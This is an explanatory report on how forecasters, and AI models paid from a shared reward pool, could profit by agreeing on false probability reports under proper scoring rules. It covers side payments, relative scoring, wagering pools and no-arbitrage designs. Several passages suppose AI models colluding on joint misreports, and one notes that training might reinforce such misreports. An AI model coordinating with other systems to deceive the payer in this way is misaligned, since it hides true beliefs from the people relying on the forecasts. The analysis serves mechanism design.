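# Side payments and arbitrage when several AI systems share one reward pool

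## How forecasters and AI models are paid together

A scoring rule is a formula that converts a probability forecast into a payment once the outcome is known. The best known comes from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*, and developers now also use it to train language models to forecast. Under a rule like Brier's, a forecaster acting alone maximizes its expected pay by reporting the probability it believes. This guarantee covers only one forecaster at a time. When someone asks several, the forecasters, or the AI models that stand in for them, might be able to agree on false reports that raise their total pay whatever the outcome, and then split the gain.

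Under the usual payment rules, forecasters can collect more as a group by coordinating their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, describe three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report 60% instead, their total pay is higher whether or not it rains. The payer receives three identical forecasts and never learns that one forecaster put the chance at 90%.

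### One forecaster and one rule

The *principal* is the person or system that asks for the forecasts and pays for them. An *outcome* is a possible result, here rain or no rain. A forecaster's *belief* is the probability it privately gives to rain, and its *report* is the probability it tells the principal. The principal sees only reports, so the pay has to give the forecaster a reason to report its belief.

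The obvious rule, paying forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, encourages them to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% and reports it honestly earns 0.40 if it rains and 0.60 if it does not, for an expected 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.52. Reporting 0% earns nothing if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, for an expected 0.60. This forecaster's expected pay is a straight line in the report (0.6 − 0.2r for a report r), so the best report is at one end of the scale, as it is for any other belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with three outcomes, in which a forecaster who believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects 0.54 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from claiming to be certain of sun.

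The *quadratic score* repairs this by bending the line. With two outcomes it pays 1 − 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability given to what happened. The 40% forecaster now earns 0.28 for an honest report if it rains and 0.68 if it does not. The expected value is again 0.52, exactly what honesty earned under the bad rule, but lying has become expensive. For a report r the forecaster expects

0.52 − 2(r − 0.4)²,

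which peaks at r = 0.4. Reporting 50% brings the expectation down to 0.50, and reporting 0% brings it down to 0.20. For any belief b the cost of a misreport is 2(r − b)², so small lies cost little and large ones a lot.

A rule is *strictly proper* when, for every belief a forecaster might hold, reporting that belief gives a strictly higher expected payment than any other report. The quadratic score and the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of p, are both strictly proper. Neyman writes "proper" for what most authors call strictly proper, while others use "proper" or "weakly proper" for rules, such as a flat fee, under which the truth does at least as well as any other report. Many papers drop the factor 2 from the quadratic score and pay 1 − (1 − p)². Neyman and Roughgarden do so in their rain example, so their totals differ from the ones below. Multiplying a rule by a positive number,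 or adding a constant, does not change which report is best.

### Several forecasters, and an agreement between them

A principal with several forecasters can make each one's pay depend on everyone's reports. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, use the term *contract function* for a rule that sets every forecaster's pay based on all the reports and the outcome. The simplest example pays each forecaster a quadratic score for its own report. A contract function is strictly proper if each forecaster, holding the others' reports fixed, expects the highest pay from reporting truthfully.

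A *coalition* is a group of participants who choose their reports together. According to Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, its members need to know each other and be able to share their beliefs and transfer money. These transfers, called *side payments*, take place outside the principal's rule.

Without side payments, the rain agreement would fail. The 90% forecaster would have no reason to join, because it expects 0.82 from an honest report and only 0.64 from saying 60%. Neyman gives a formula that gives every member a reason to join. Each receives what it would have been paid for an honest report, plus an equal share of the group's gain. The gain here is 0.28 under either outcome, or about 0.09 per member. The table shows the rounded amounts, first for rain and then for no rain.

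| Belief | Honest pay | Pay if all say 60% | Side payment received | Final pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.28 | −0.31 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.28 | −0.09 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.98 / −0.62 | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.39 / −0.81 | 1.07 / −0.53 |
| Group | 1.76 / 0.56 | 2.04 / 0.84 | 0 / 0 | 2.04 / 0.84 |

Every member ends up with more than it would have by reporting honestly, whatever the weather. Chun and Shachter proved that such an agreement exists under every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, whenever the members disagree.

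The agreement needs enforcing because strict properness still applies to each member of the coalition. Once the others have reported 60%, the 40% forecaster expects 0.08 more from the principal by breaking the agreement and reporting 40%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that members can commit in advance to how they will redistribute the money. People might do this through a contract, or through an intermediary who collects the beliefs and files the reports. It is much less clear how AI models might do it.

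### Three things that "arbitrage" can mean

In finance, arbitrage means profit without risk. Papers on forecasting use the word in at least three senses, and a rule that is "arbitrage-free" in one sense may fail badly in another.

As Freeman and colleagues and Neyman and Roughgarden use the term, a contract function admits arbitrage if some coalition can change its reports, while everyone else's stay fixed, so that its total pay is at least as high under every outcome and strictly higher under at least one. In this report, "arbitrage" without a qualifier has this meaning. Chun and Shachter's original definition is stricter, since the coalition must gain under every outcome and must be able to do so whenever its members disagree. A contract function that allows such a gain only for some unusual set of reports therefore admits arbitrage under the later definition but not under theirs.

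In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues use "arbitrage" to mean something a single participant in a betting pool can do alone. A participant has an arbitrage opportunity when some report guarantees no loss under either outcome and a gain under at least one. Suppose a fourth person, who knows nothing about the weather, joins the three forecasters and receives their own quadratic score minus the average of the other three scores. By reporting 60%, this person makes 0.09 whether or not it rains. Chen and colleagues point out that strict properness does not rule this out, because a participant with a definite belief would still expect more from reporting that belief, at the risk of a loss. They add that arbitrage is harder in practice when everyone reports at once, because nobody knows which report is safe.

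Neyman and Roughgarden end their paper by defining *expected arbitrage* as a joint misreport that at least one coalition member expects to raise the coalition's total and no member expects to lower it, each judging by its own belief, even if the total could fall. Suppose the three forecasters all say 65% rather than 60%. The group gains 0.505 if it rains but loses 0.095 if it stays dry, so this is not arbitrage. It is expected arbitrage, because even the 40% forecaster, the most doubtful about rain, expects the total to rise by 0.145. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, looks for rules that exclude expected arbitrage too. This is a stricter requirement because any arbitrage is also expected arbitrage, apart from edge cases involving outcomes that members consider impossible.

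| Term | Who misreports | Compared with | What the misreport achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | A coalition | Its total pay before the change | Never a lower total, and a higher one under some outcome |
| One-player arbitrage | One participant | Zero profit | Never a loss, and a profit under some outcome |
| Expected arbitrage | A coalition | The total each member expected before the change | No member expects a lower total, and at least one expects a higher one |

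### Four ways to pay a group

How much room a coalition has depends on how the principal turns scores into pay. Most schemes are versions of four.

*Separate scores* are the scheme used so far: each forecaster receives its own quadratic score and the others do not matter.

*Relative scores* subtract the group's average from each forecaster's own score. If it rains, the three honest forecasters receive −0.31, −0.09 and 0.39, which add up to zero apart from rounding. These match the side payments in the table above because Neyman's formula also gives each member the difference between its honest score and the average honest score. A forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting truthfully, because its pay is two thirds of its own score minus a term it cannot affect. The three cannot gain as a group because their total pay is fixed, but two of them can still combine against the third.

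In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found another problem with relative pay on public forecasting sites. A forecaster ranked against others profits from their mistakes, so it has reason to withhold what it knows. It could even open puppet accounts and fill them with bad forecasts to make its own forecasts look better.

One suggested remedy is to pay a group for its joint score, so that members want each other to do well. The simplest version, *equal shares*, splits the sum of the separate scores evenly. Each of the three forecasters then receives 0.59 if it rains and 0.19 if it does not. A forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting truthfully, although the incentive is only a third as strong. But a coalition no longer needs side payments. When all three say 60%, each share rises by 0.09 under both outcomes, because the principal's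 rule already divides the gain, even with the 90% forecaster, who had to be compensated under separate scores.

The fourth scheme pays everyone for the accuracy of the *combined forecast*. It is the only one of the four that gives a forecaster acting alone a reason to lie, though it sounds the most sensible because the principal will often act on the combined forecast. Suppose the principal averages the three reports and pays each forecaster the quadratic score of the average. Honest reports of 40%, 50% and 90% average 60%. The 40% forecaster thinks that is too high and expects a payment of 0.44. It would have to report −20% to bring the average down to 40%, which is impossible, so it reports 0%, which lowers the average to 47% and raises its expected pay to 0.51. The 90% forecaster has the same reason to report 100%. If each responds to the others, the reports settle at 0%, 50% and 100%,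 with an average of 50%.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) analyses this pull in a setting where nobody pays for forecasts. A group invests its common wealth based on the average of its members' reported beliefs. All the members want more wealth and have the same attitude to risk. Even so, with two members, each one's best report is twice its own belief minus the other's report, cut off at 0 and 1, so their reports are polarised even if their beliefs differ only moderately. The paper assumes that members know one another's beliefs and don't revise their own. Forecasters who would change their minds on hearing a colleague's number have less reason to pull the average back towards their own belief.

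Mixing the schemes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sempere and Lawsen propose a "collaborative" rule that rewards a weighted sum of a forecaster's own accuracy and the aggregate's. The rule is not strictly proper in the sense above, although they call it proper and leave the proof to the reader. If the two parts have equal weight and the others report 50% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 40% gets the highest expected reward by reporting 34%.

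| Scheme | Pay of the 40% forecaster if all are honest (rain / dry) | Group total (rain / dry) | Its best report acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.28 / 0.68 | 1.76 / 0.56 | 40% |
| Relative scores | −0.31 / 0.49 | 0 / 0 | 40% |
| Equal shares | 0.59 / 0.19 | 1.76 / 0.56 | 40% |
| Combined forecast | 0.68 / 0.28 | 2.04 / 0.84 | 0% |

### What counts as pay for an AI model

All of this theory assumes that participants value money. For an AI model, "reward" can mean three different things, and the theory applies better to some than to others.

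The closest fit is paying the model's operator. Chen and colleagues give the example of an online advertising exchange where companies bet on how likely an arriving visitor is to respond to each of several ads. Bets must arrive within milliseconds, so machine-learning systems produce the forecasts. The companies keep the winnings, so a side payment is an ordinary transfer between firms.

Reward can also be points that appear in an agent's context, the text it works from, such as a running score or an instruction that the team will split a bonus. These points affect the agent's behavior only through what the model has already learned to do with such text.

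In machine learning, a reward is usually a number used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which a reward function grades the model's outputs and training adjusts the model to maximize the average grade. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way, using strictly proper scoring rules and about 7,000 questions drawn from the news. The model made eight forecasts per question. The training procedure scored each forecast, subtracted the average score of the eight, and made the forecasts that beat the average more likely. Relative scores for eight forecasters are calculated the same way, with one forecast from each person instead of eight from one model.

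Training differs from payment in ways that matter for collusion. Sempere and Lawsen note that a platform only gives human forecasters incentives, whereas training shapes a model's behaviour directly. A strictly proper rule determines which report is best, but finite training may not reach it. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five such rules and got forecasters with visibly different calibration, although they ran most of the rules only once. Training can in principle make a joint misreport more common if it scores well often enough, even if no one proposes it. An agreement would not need side payments if the models shared the reward equally. Agreements that do depend on side payments are hard to carry out, because a model has no obvious way to give part of its training reward to another model.

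## 1983 to 2011: ordinary scoring rules reward a group for hiding disagreement

The discovery that forecasters can profit from agreeing on a false report came out of a survey on another question. In 1983 Simon French reviewed how people with different opinions might settle on a single probability. *The Group Consensus Problem* (Chang, 1985) describes the two cases he distinguished. In a "group decision problem", the members have to act on their joint forecast, for example by choosing how much of a product to make. In a "text-book problem", they only have to give an opinion that others may later use for purposes not yet specified, as when several meteorologists have to issue one forecast.

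Freeman and colleagues also credit French, in his survey published in 1985, with showing that a group under the quadratic score earns more by reporting its average belief than by reporting honestly, unless its members already agree, and that the same is true of every concave scoring rule. A rule is concave if the pay under each outcome, plotted against the report, curves downward like a hill, so the average of several different reports earns more than those reports earn on average. Suppose three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If it rains, honest reports earn an average of 0.59 under the quadratic score, while a report of 60% earns 0.68. If it stays dry, the figures are 0.19 and 0.28. Under either outcome, the group gains about 0.28 in total by reporting 60%, or 0.09 per forecaster.

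A linear rule, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, offers no such gain. Under it the three would collect 1.80 with rain and 1.20 without, whether they reported honestly or all said 60%. The curvature of ordinary scoring rules gives a lone forecaster a reason to be honest, but it also lets a group profit by averaging its reports.

### Chun and Shachter's proof

Some strictly proper rules are not concave, so French's argument does not apply to them. Chun and Shachter, at Stanford University, found a proof that covers every strictly proper rule for an event with two outcomes.

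It starts from a function G, where G(p) is the pay that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the quadratic score,

G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p),

which is 0.52 at 40%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.82 at 90%. The graph is a shallow bowl, lowest at 50%, because honest forecasters expect more the surer they are. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that every strictly proper rule comes from some strictly convex (bowl-shaped) G, and that G determines the payments for a report r:

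pay if it rains = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

pay if it stays dry = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the bowl at r. On a graph, the straight line that touches the bowl at r shows both payments. Its height at the right-hand edge, where the probability of rain is 100%, is the pay if it rains, and its height at the left-hand edge is the pay if it stays dry.

The slope G′(r) is how much more a forecaster earns if it rains than if it doesn't. For the quadratic score the slope is 4r − 2, so the 40% forecaster earns 0.40 less if it rains, the 50% forecaster earns the same either way, and the 90% forecaster earns 1.60 more if it rains.

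Chun and Shachter choose the common report q so that

G′(q) = the average of G′(p) over the members of the coalition.

Exactly one report satisfies this condition. The slope of a strictly convex curve always increases, so it equals the average slope at only one point, between the lowest and highest beliefs. In the rain example, the slopes −0.40, 0 and 1.60 average 0.40, and solving 4q − 2 = 0.40 gives q = 60%.

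When every member reports q, the coalition as a whole has the same amount riding on rain as it had under honesty, because q has the average slope. Whatever the coalition gains if it rains, it must therefore also gain if it stays dry. What remains is to show that the gain is positive. A bowl lies above every line that touches it from below, so for each member whose belief p differs from q,

G(q) > G(p) + (q − p)G′(p).

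We now add (1 − q)G′(p) to both sides and sum over the members. On the left, the slopes G′(p) add up to the same total as if every member had slope G′(q), so the left side equals what the coalition earns if everyone reports q and it rains. On the right, the terms containing q cancel, leaving G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) for each member, which is the honest pay if it rains. The left side is larger if at least one member's belief differs from q, which is always true when members disagree.

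The gain is the sum of the gaps between the bowl at q and each member's line at the same point. For the quadratic score each gap is 2(q − p)², so the three forecasters contribute 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, for a total of 0.28. This equals the sum of the squared distances between the members' forecasts and their mean, counting both the probability of rain and the probability of no rain. Like a variance, it grows with the square of the disagreement. Chun and Shachter compare two members who believe 20% and 80% with two who believe 40% and 60%. Both pairs would report 50%, but the first pair's beliefs are three times as far apart, so its gain is nine times as large.

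Ten years later, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) described the construction geometrically in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. The average of the members' lines moves straight up until it touches the bowl at q. The distance it rises is the gain per member, here 0.093.

They also showed that no other joint misreport guarantees as much, even if the members file different numbers. Under a strictly proper rule, a person who believed the probability was 60% would expect more from three reports of 60% than from any other three reports. No other set can therefore pay the coalition at least as much under both outcomes, because this person would then expect at least as much from it. Many other reports still guarantee a smaller profit. Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that any common report between 54.6% and 63.7% does so in the rain example.

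With three or more outcomes, G becomes a surface and its slope has several components. Chun and Shachter proved the result in this case for concave rules and for one rule that is not concave, the spherical score. Neyman and Roughgarden extended it to every rule under which some forecast has the average slope. Such a forecast always exists with two outcomes, and with three or more it exists under the rules in common use, though not under every rule.

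### The common report under three standard rules

The scoring rule determines which false consensus gives the group the largest guaranteed gain. Under the quadratic score, it is the ordinary average of the members' probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, it is a geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With two outcomes, this is equivalent to taking the geometric average of the odds. The three forecasters give odds on rain of 2 to 3, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. The product is 6, and its cube root is about 1.82, or a probability of 64.5%. If all three report 64.5%, the group gains 0.40 whether or not it rains. Because the logarithmic score is concave, the group would also gain either way by reporting the ordinary average of 60%, but the gain would be 0.18 with rain and 0.76 without.

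The *spherical score* treats a forecast as an arrow with coordinates p and 1 − p. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the arrow's length, √(p² + (1 − p)²). This is the same as stretching the arrow to length one and paying the coordinate for that outcome. The average of several stretched arrows is shorter than one unless the forecasts are all the same. Adding the same amount to both coordinates of the average brings it back to length one. The common report is the forecast that points in the resulting direction, and the amount added is each member's gain.

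Since this score is not concave, members who all report the ordinary average of their beliefs can score less in total than if they had reported honestly. In Chun and Shachter's example, two members believe 10% and 40%. If both report the average, 25%, their combined score is 0.03 lower than with honest reports when the event happens. If both report 27.5%, it is 0.04 higher whether or not the event happens.

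| Rule | Common report | With beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90% | Total gain, in the rule's own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Arithmetic mean | 60.0% | 0.28 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric mean, rescaled | 64.5% | 0.40 |
| Spherical | Mean of the forecasts at length one, restored to length one | 57.2% | 0.15 |

### The side contract

The agreement raises the total, but each member expects to lose by it if they keep what the principal pays them. Judging by their own beliefs, the three forecasters expect to lose 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18 if they all say 60%, so all of them would refuse, not only the 90% forecaster.

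The side contract makes up for these losses by giving each member what it would have earned by reporting honestly, plus a third of the gain. For example, the 40% forecaster pays 0.307 if it rains and receives 0.493 if it stays dry.

These transfers are bets on the weather. When all three members report 60%, each earns 0.40 more if it rains than if it doesn't. The transfers change this stake by −0.80, −0.40 and 1.20, restoring the stakes of −0.40, 0 and 1.60 that the members would have had under honest reporting. The transfers sum to zero because 60% was chosen to give each member the average of the three honest stakes, so the group needs no outside money. Because the members disagree about the weather, all three expect to win their bets. By their own beliefs, the transfers are worth 0.173, 0.113 and 0.273, which covers each member's expected loss from misreporting and leaves each with an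 expected gain of 0.093.

When members share a pooled reward equally, they don't need this contract, because each gets the same amount no matter whose report earned the money. They also don't need a treasurer or a way to transfer money.

Even with pooling, the 40% forecaster expects to gain by breaking the agreement and going back to 40% while the others stay at 60%, but only by 0.027, a third of what it would expect to gain without pooling. The 90% forecaster has good reason to object, because it expects every member to lose 0.107 if that happens.

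The members may also argue over which number to report. When they all file the same report and share the reward equally, each earns that report's quadratic score, so each wants the report to match its own belief. Chang proved that, for members who judge a joint forecast by a strictly proper rule, a number is worth considering exactly when it lies between the lowest and highest beliefs. For any number outside that range, there is a number inside it that every member prefers. By this test, the three members could defend any report from 40% to 90%. Only the wish for a guaranteed gain narrows the choice to around 60%.

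### Taking the gain from other forecasters

When forecasters are scored separately, the principal pays for the coalition's gain. Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed relative scores in 2004. These keep the total fixed, so a coalition can gain only at the expense of forecasters outside it. Chun and Shachter calculated how much a coalition can gain this way.

Suppose the 40% and 90% forecasters both report 65%, their average, while the 50% forecaster stays honest. Under separate scores they would gain 0.25. Under relative scores, raising their own scores also raises the average that the rule subtracts from them. As they make up two thirds of the group, they lose two thirds of the gain and keep 0.083. The 50% forecaster loses exactly 0.083 under either outcome, although it has done nothing different. In general,

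gain under relative scores = (1 − coalition's share) × gain under separate scores,

where the share is a share of the money staked if participants stake different amounts.

When forecasters are scored separately, a coalition should admit everyone. Under relative scores, each new member adds disagreement the coalition can exploit but leaves fewer outsiders to pay for it. Chun and Shachter calculated the best coalition size in a large group of forecasters with equal stakes and no predictable differences in belief. The expected gain is then proportional to the product of the coalition's stakes and the outsiders' stakes, so it is largest when the coalition holds half the pool.

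Chun and Shachter point out that members who care about their own share would rather keep the coalition smaller. Under the quadratic score, a coalition of c members among n forecasters has an expected gain proportional to (c − 1)(1 − c/n). With 100 forecasters, the total gain peaks at about 50 members, but the gain per member peaks at 10.

### Markets that pay for improvements

Under Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* (2003), forecasters report one after another. Each receives the score of its report minus the score of the previous report, so it earns money by improving the current forecast and loses money by making it worse.

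What a coalition can gain by misreporting here depends on the order of reports. If two members report in succession, the first member's score is subtracted from the second member's pay, so it cancels out of their joint total. Together they receive the second report's score minus the score of the forecast that preceded both, and misreporting the first number gains them nothing. If the 50% forecaster reports between the 40% and 90% forecasters, nothing cancels, and those two can both report 65% and gain the full 0.25 they would have gained under separate scores.

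Chun and Shachter therefore proved that arbitrage is possible in such markets if an outsider reports before each coalition member and the outsiders' reports don't depend on what the coalition members report. They call these conditions "rather strong". The second fails when traders learn from the forecast the market displays, because a trader who does so will report something different after seeing 65% than after seeing 40%. It holds for traders who stick to their own beliefs whatever the market shows, which is a common assumption in the theory of these markets.

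### An intermediary who knows nothing

Forecasters can belong to a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that makes it easy to enter forecasts in a prediction market. The portal pays its customers what the market would have paid them for their own forecasts, but submits the same report for all of them instead. If the three rain forecasters used the portal and were scored separately, its owner would keep the whole gain of 0.28. The owner needs no opinion about the weather to make this profit. An owner who has one would expect a higher profit from submitting it for every customer, but would risk a loss.

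Neyman and Roughgarden describe a contractor in a similar position. A principal hires the contractor, who knows nothing about the subject, to supply one forecast. The contractor hires the three forecasters, promises each a third of that forecaster's own quadratic score, and reports 60%. Whatever happens, the contractor keeps 0.093, the difference between its own score and what it pays the forecasters.

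An intermediary of this kind also avoids two problems that a coalition of equals faces. Its customers don't have to keep a promise about what to report, because the intermediary files all the reports. It is also in their interest to tell the intermediary the truth, because it pays them by a strictly proper rule and keeps the whole gain.

Members who share the gain have a reason to lie to one another, because exaggerating their disagreement increases the gain. Suppose each member receives the score of the number it told the coalition plus a third of the gain. If the 40% forecaster knows that the others will declare 50% and 90%, its best declaration is about 31%. The 90% forecaster does best to declare a 100% chance of rain if the others honestly declare 40% and 50%.

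Chun and Shachter give conditions under which members tell one another the truth. The principal uses the quadratic score, the coalition reports the weighted average of what its members declare, and the members divide the gain in proportion to their weights. Each member must also expect the others' beliefs to average out to its own. It then has no reason to exaggerate in either direction, so honesty is its best response if everyone else is honest. Chun and Shachter consider the last condition reasonable for people who accept the "wisdom of crowds". It is less reasonable for a member who knows it is an outlier, like the 90% forecaster, and most of the gain comes from outliers.

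In a doctoral thesis with the same title as Chun and Shachter's paper, Chun adds that a player should take any chance to join a coalition.

It is hard to know how often forecasters do this. Freeman and colleagues allow that it might be rare because coordinating is difficult, but they note that organisers often put forecasters into small groups to discuss a question before reporting. Discussion can make forecasts more accurate, but it also gives members a chance to collude. Chun and Shachter compare the situation with second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly, but bidders who cooperate in a ring do better, and outsiders have trouble detecting such rings or proving they exist.

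### What the principal loses

Under separate scores, the principal pays 0.28 more for the three rain forecasts and learns less from them. The principal pays nothing extra under relative scores, but honest forecasters outside the coalition lose money and so have less reason to take part.

The damage to the information is probably more serious. Three reports of 60% look like a consensus, so the principal may trust the number too much. If it had seen 40%, 50% and 90%, it might have asked why one forecaster was so confident, or hired a fourth. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that the principal also can't apply its own judgement of the forecasters. If it trusts the 90% forecaster twice as much as each of the others, honest reports would lead it to put the chance of rain at 67.5%, but three identical reports give it only 60%. It also can't learn whom to trust next time, because if it rains the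 colluders all score 0.68, whereas honest reports would have scored 0.28, 0.50 and 0.98.

Chun and Shachter identify one case in which collusion leaves the information intact. If the principal pays by the quadratic score and will use only the weighted average of the reports, with the same weights that determine the pay, then the coalition reports the number the principal would have calculated from honest reports. Neyman and Roughgarden turn this into the advice that a principal who expects collusion should first choose how to combine the forecasts, then pay by the scoring rule under which colluders would all report that combination. For example, a principal who wants a geometric average should use the logarithmic score.

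The advice protects only the combined number, and the principal still pays the coalition's gain. It also relies on the coalition choosing the report with the largest guaranteed gain. Three forecasters who accepted a smaller gain could all report 55%, or all report 63%, and the principal could not tell from the reports how far they were from the true average.

Chun and Shachter had hoped to use their results to design a payment rule that resists cooperation. But they found that separate scores allowed arbitrage under every strictly proper rule with two outcomes, relative scores allowed it for every coalition smaller than the whole group, and market scoring rules allowed it when the reports came in certain orders. In 2011 they wrote that it was still an open question whether any strictly proper rule could exclude arbitrage, "but it seems unlikely". Ten years later, Neyman and Roughgarden proved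 that such a rule exists.

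## 2004 to 2019: betting pools, sure profits and side bets

While Chun and Shachter studied what forecasters can gain together, other researchers designed payment rules for a principal with no money to spend. In a *wagering mechanism*, participants pool money staked on their forecasts, and the less accurate pay the more accurate. These pools turned out to allow one-player arbitrage, in which a participant who knows nothing about the event makes a sure profit from the others' disagreement.

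### Pools that finance themselves

In 2004, Kilgour and Gerchak proposed relative scores, which pay each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. These already cost the principal nothing, but everyone has to risk the same amount, and the rule rewards anyone who enters twice. Suppose the 90% forecaster opens a second account and reports 90% from both. Each account earns two thirds of what the single account did, because one of the three scores in the average subtracted from its own is now the other account's identical score. Together they earn four thirds as much, so by its own belief the forecaster expects 0.55 instead of 0.41.

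Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solved both problems with the *weighted-score* pool, in which participants choose their own stakes. A participant who stakes m gets back

m × (1 + s − S),

where s is the participant's score and S is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. Scores have to lie between 0 and 1, so that nobody can lose more than they staked. The quadratic score runs from −1 to 1, so the pool uses half of it plus a half, which is 1 − (1 − p)². Suppose the three rain forecasters stake $100 each. If it rains, they score 0.64, 0.75 and 0.99, for an average of 0.793. The 40% forecaster gets back $84.67, the 50% forecaster $95.67 and the 90% forecaster $119.67.

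*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) derives this formula from racetrack betting. In a *parimutuel* pool, the people who picked the winner share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes, so the best bet depends on how much others have bet on each horse. The paper removes this dependence by multiplying every gain and loss by the fraction of the pot that was on the winner. A bettor's net result is then the stake times a difference: 1 for a correct pick or 0 for a wrong one, minus the fraction of the pot that was on the winner. The last step replaces the 1 or 0 with a strictly proper score, so that participants can report probabilities.

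In 2008 Lambert and colleagues proved that weighted-score pools have seven properties:

- The pool pays out exactly what it takes in (budget balance).
- Payouts do not depend on who the participants are.
- Each participant expects the most from an honest report.
- Nobody expects to lose by joining and reporting honestly.
- A participant who expects a profit expects a larger one from a larger stake.
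- Splitting a stake among several accounts with the same report changes nobody's total.
- When one participant's expected payout rises because it changed its report, nobody else's rises (normality).

They also proved that, among rules with smooth payouts, only weighted-score pools combine budget balance, anonymity, truthfulness, normality and protection against account splitting. The designer can still choose the scoring rule and let it vary with the size of the pot.

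The same paper also claims that a group, like an individual, maximizes its expected total only when every member reports honestly. This holds for members who share one belief, but Chun and Shachter showed three years later that members who disagree can profit at the expense of outsiders.

### A certain profit for one participant

Suppose the 40% and 90% forecasters each stake $100, and a third person who knows nothing about the weather also stakes $100. The third person can report 65%, the average of the other two forecasts, and make a profit of $4.17 whether or not it rains.

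The profit is easiest to see by treating the pool as a set of bets between pairs of participants, as Lambert and colleagues did in 2014. With the quadratic score, each pair in effect bets on rain at a price halfway between their two forecasts. The newcomer pays the 40% forecaster 52.5 cents on the dollar for a claim that pays $16.67 if it rains, and sells an identical claim to the 90% forecaster at 77.5 cents. The claims cancel out, so the newcomer keeps 25 cents on the dollar.

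Chen and colleagues discovered this flaw in 2014 and showed that it exists in every weighted-score pool with a smooth scoring rule, as long as the other participants disagree. The newcomer earns the same amount under both outcomes by filing the report that the others would have filed as a coalition. The newcomer can also file a nearby report without risking a loss. If the others report 40% and 90%, any report from 57.0% to 69.6% is safe.

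Honest reporting is still the best strategy in the pool for participants who care only about their average winnings. Suppose the third participant is the 50% forecaster. With an honest report, the forecaster wins $15.67 if the day is dry and loses $4.33 if it rains, for an expected profit of $5.67. That is more than the certain $4.17 from reporting 65%, but a cautious forecaster might prefer the certain profit.

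Chen and colleagues also proved that other designs are likely to have the same problem. They assumed that payouts change continuously with a participant's report, that nobody loses when everyone agrees, and that a participant's expected profit is lowest when the others report exactly what it believes. Under these conditions, an honest participant expects a profit whenever the others disagree, whatever its own belief is. A report of 100% must therefore make money if it rains, and a report of 0% must make money if it stays dry. Unless one of these extreme reports makes money under both outcomes, some report between them earns the same amount whether or not it rains. That amount must be positive, because a participant who believed the reported probability would expect a profit from reporting it.

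### Who keeps the profit

Participants who all report at once cannot tell which number is safe, but the principal sees every report before it pays anyone. It can therefore calculate the safe number for each participant and keep the profit itself. In the *no-arbitrage* pool that Chen and colleagues designed, a participant's net pay is

m × (others' stakes ÷ all stakes) × (own score − score of the others' combined forecast).

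The weighted-score pool uses the same formula but subtracts the average of the other participants' scores. With the quadratic score, the formula above instead subtracts the score of their average forecast, which is higher than their average score whenever they disagree. Both amounts are *leave-one-out baselines*, meaning that they depend only on the other participants, so subtracting them does not affect which report is best.

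This removes the sure profit because a participant who copies the others' combined forecast now earns zero, and any other report loses money under one of the outcomes. Chen and colleagues proved that every smooth pool that is truthful, attracts willing participants and excludes one-player arbitrage must work this way, comparing each participant with a single forecast that the others determine.

The table shows each forecaster's net gain or loss in dollars on a $100 stake, first for rain and then for no rain.

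| Forecast | Weighted-score pool | No-arbitrage pool |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −15.33 / 24.67 | −18.00 / 22.00 |
| 50% | −4.33 / 15.67 | −8.50 / 11.50 |
| 90% | 19.67 / −40.33 | 19.50 / −40.50 |
| Principal | 0 / 0 | 7.00 / 7.00 |

The principal earns $7 either way, which is the sum of what an arbitrageur could have made in each forecaster's place ($2.67, $4.17 and $0.17). The principal can also change when it profits by combining the forecasts differently. In one version, it breaks even whenever every participant leaned towards the outcome that happened.

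With a suitable way of combining forecasts, the new pool is still truthful, anonymous, worth joining and safe against split accounts. It no longer balances its budget exactly, but it guarantees that the principal never loses money. Chen and colleagues had to give up normality, so a participant can now benefit when a rival improves. In the example, the 50% forecaster expects to earn $1.50. If the 40% forecaster switches to 50%, which the 50% forecaster considers correct, the average of the other two forecasts moves from 65% to 70%, further from 50%. The 50% forecaster then expects to earn $2.67.

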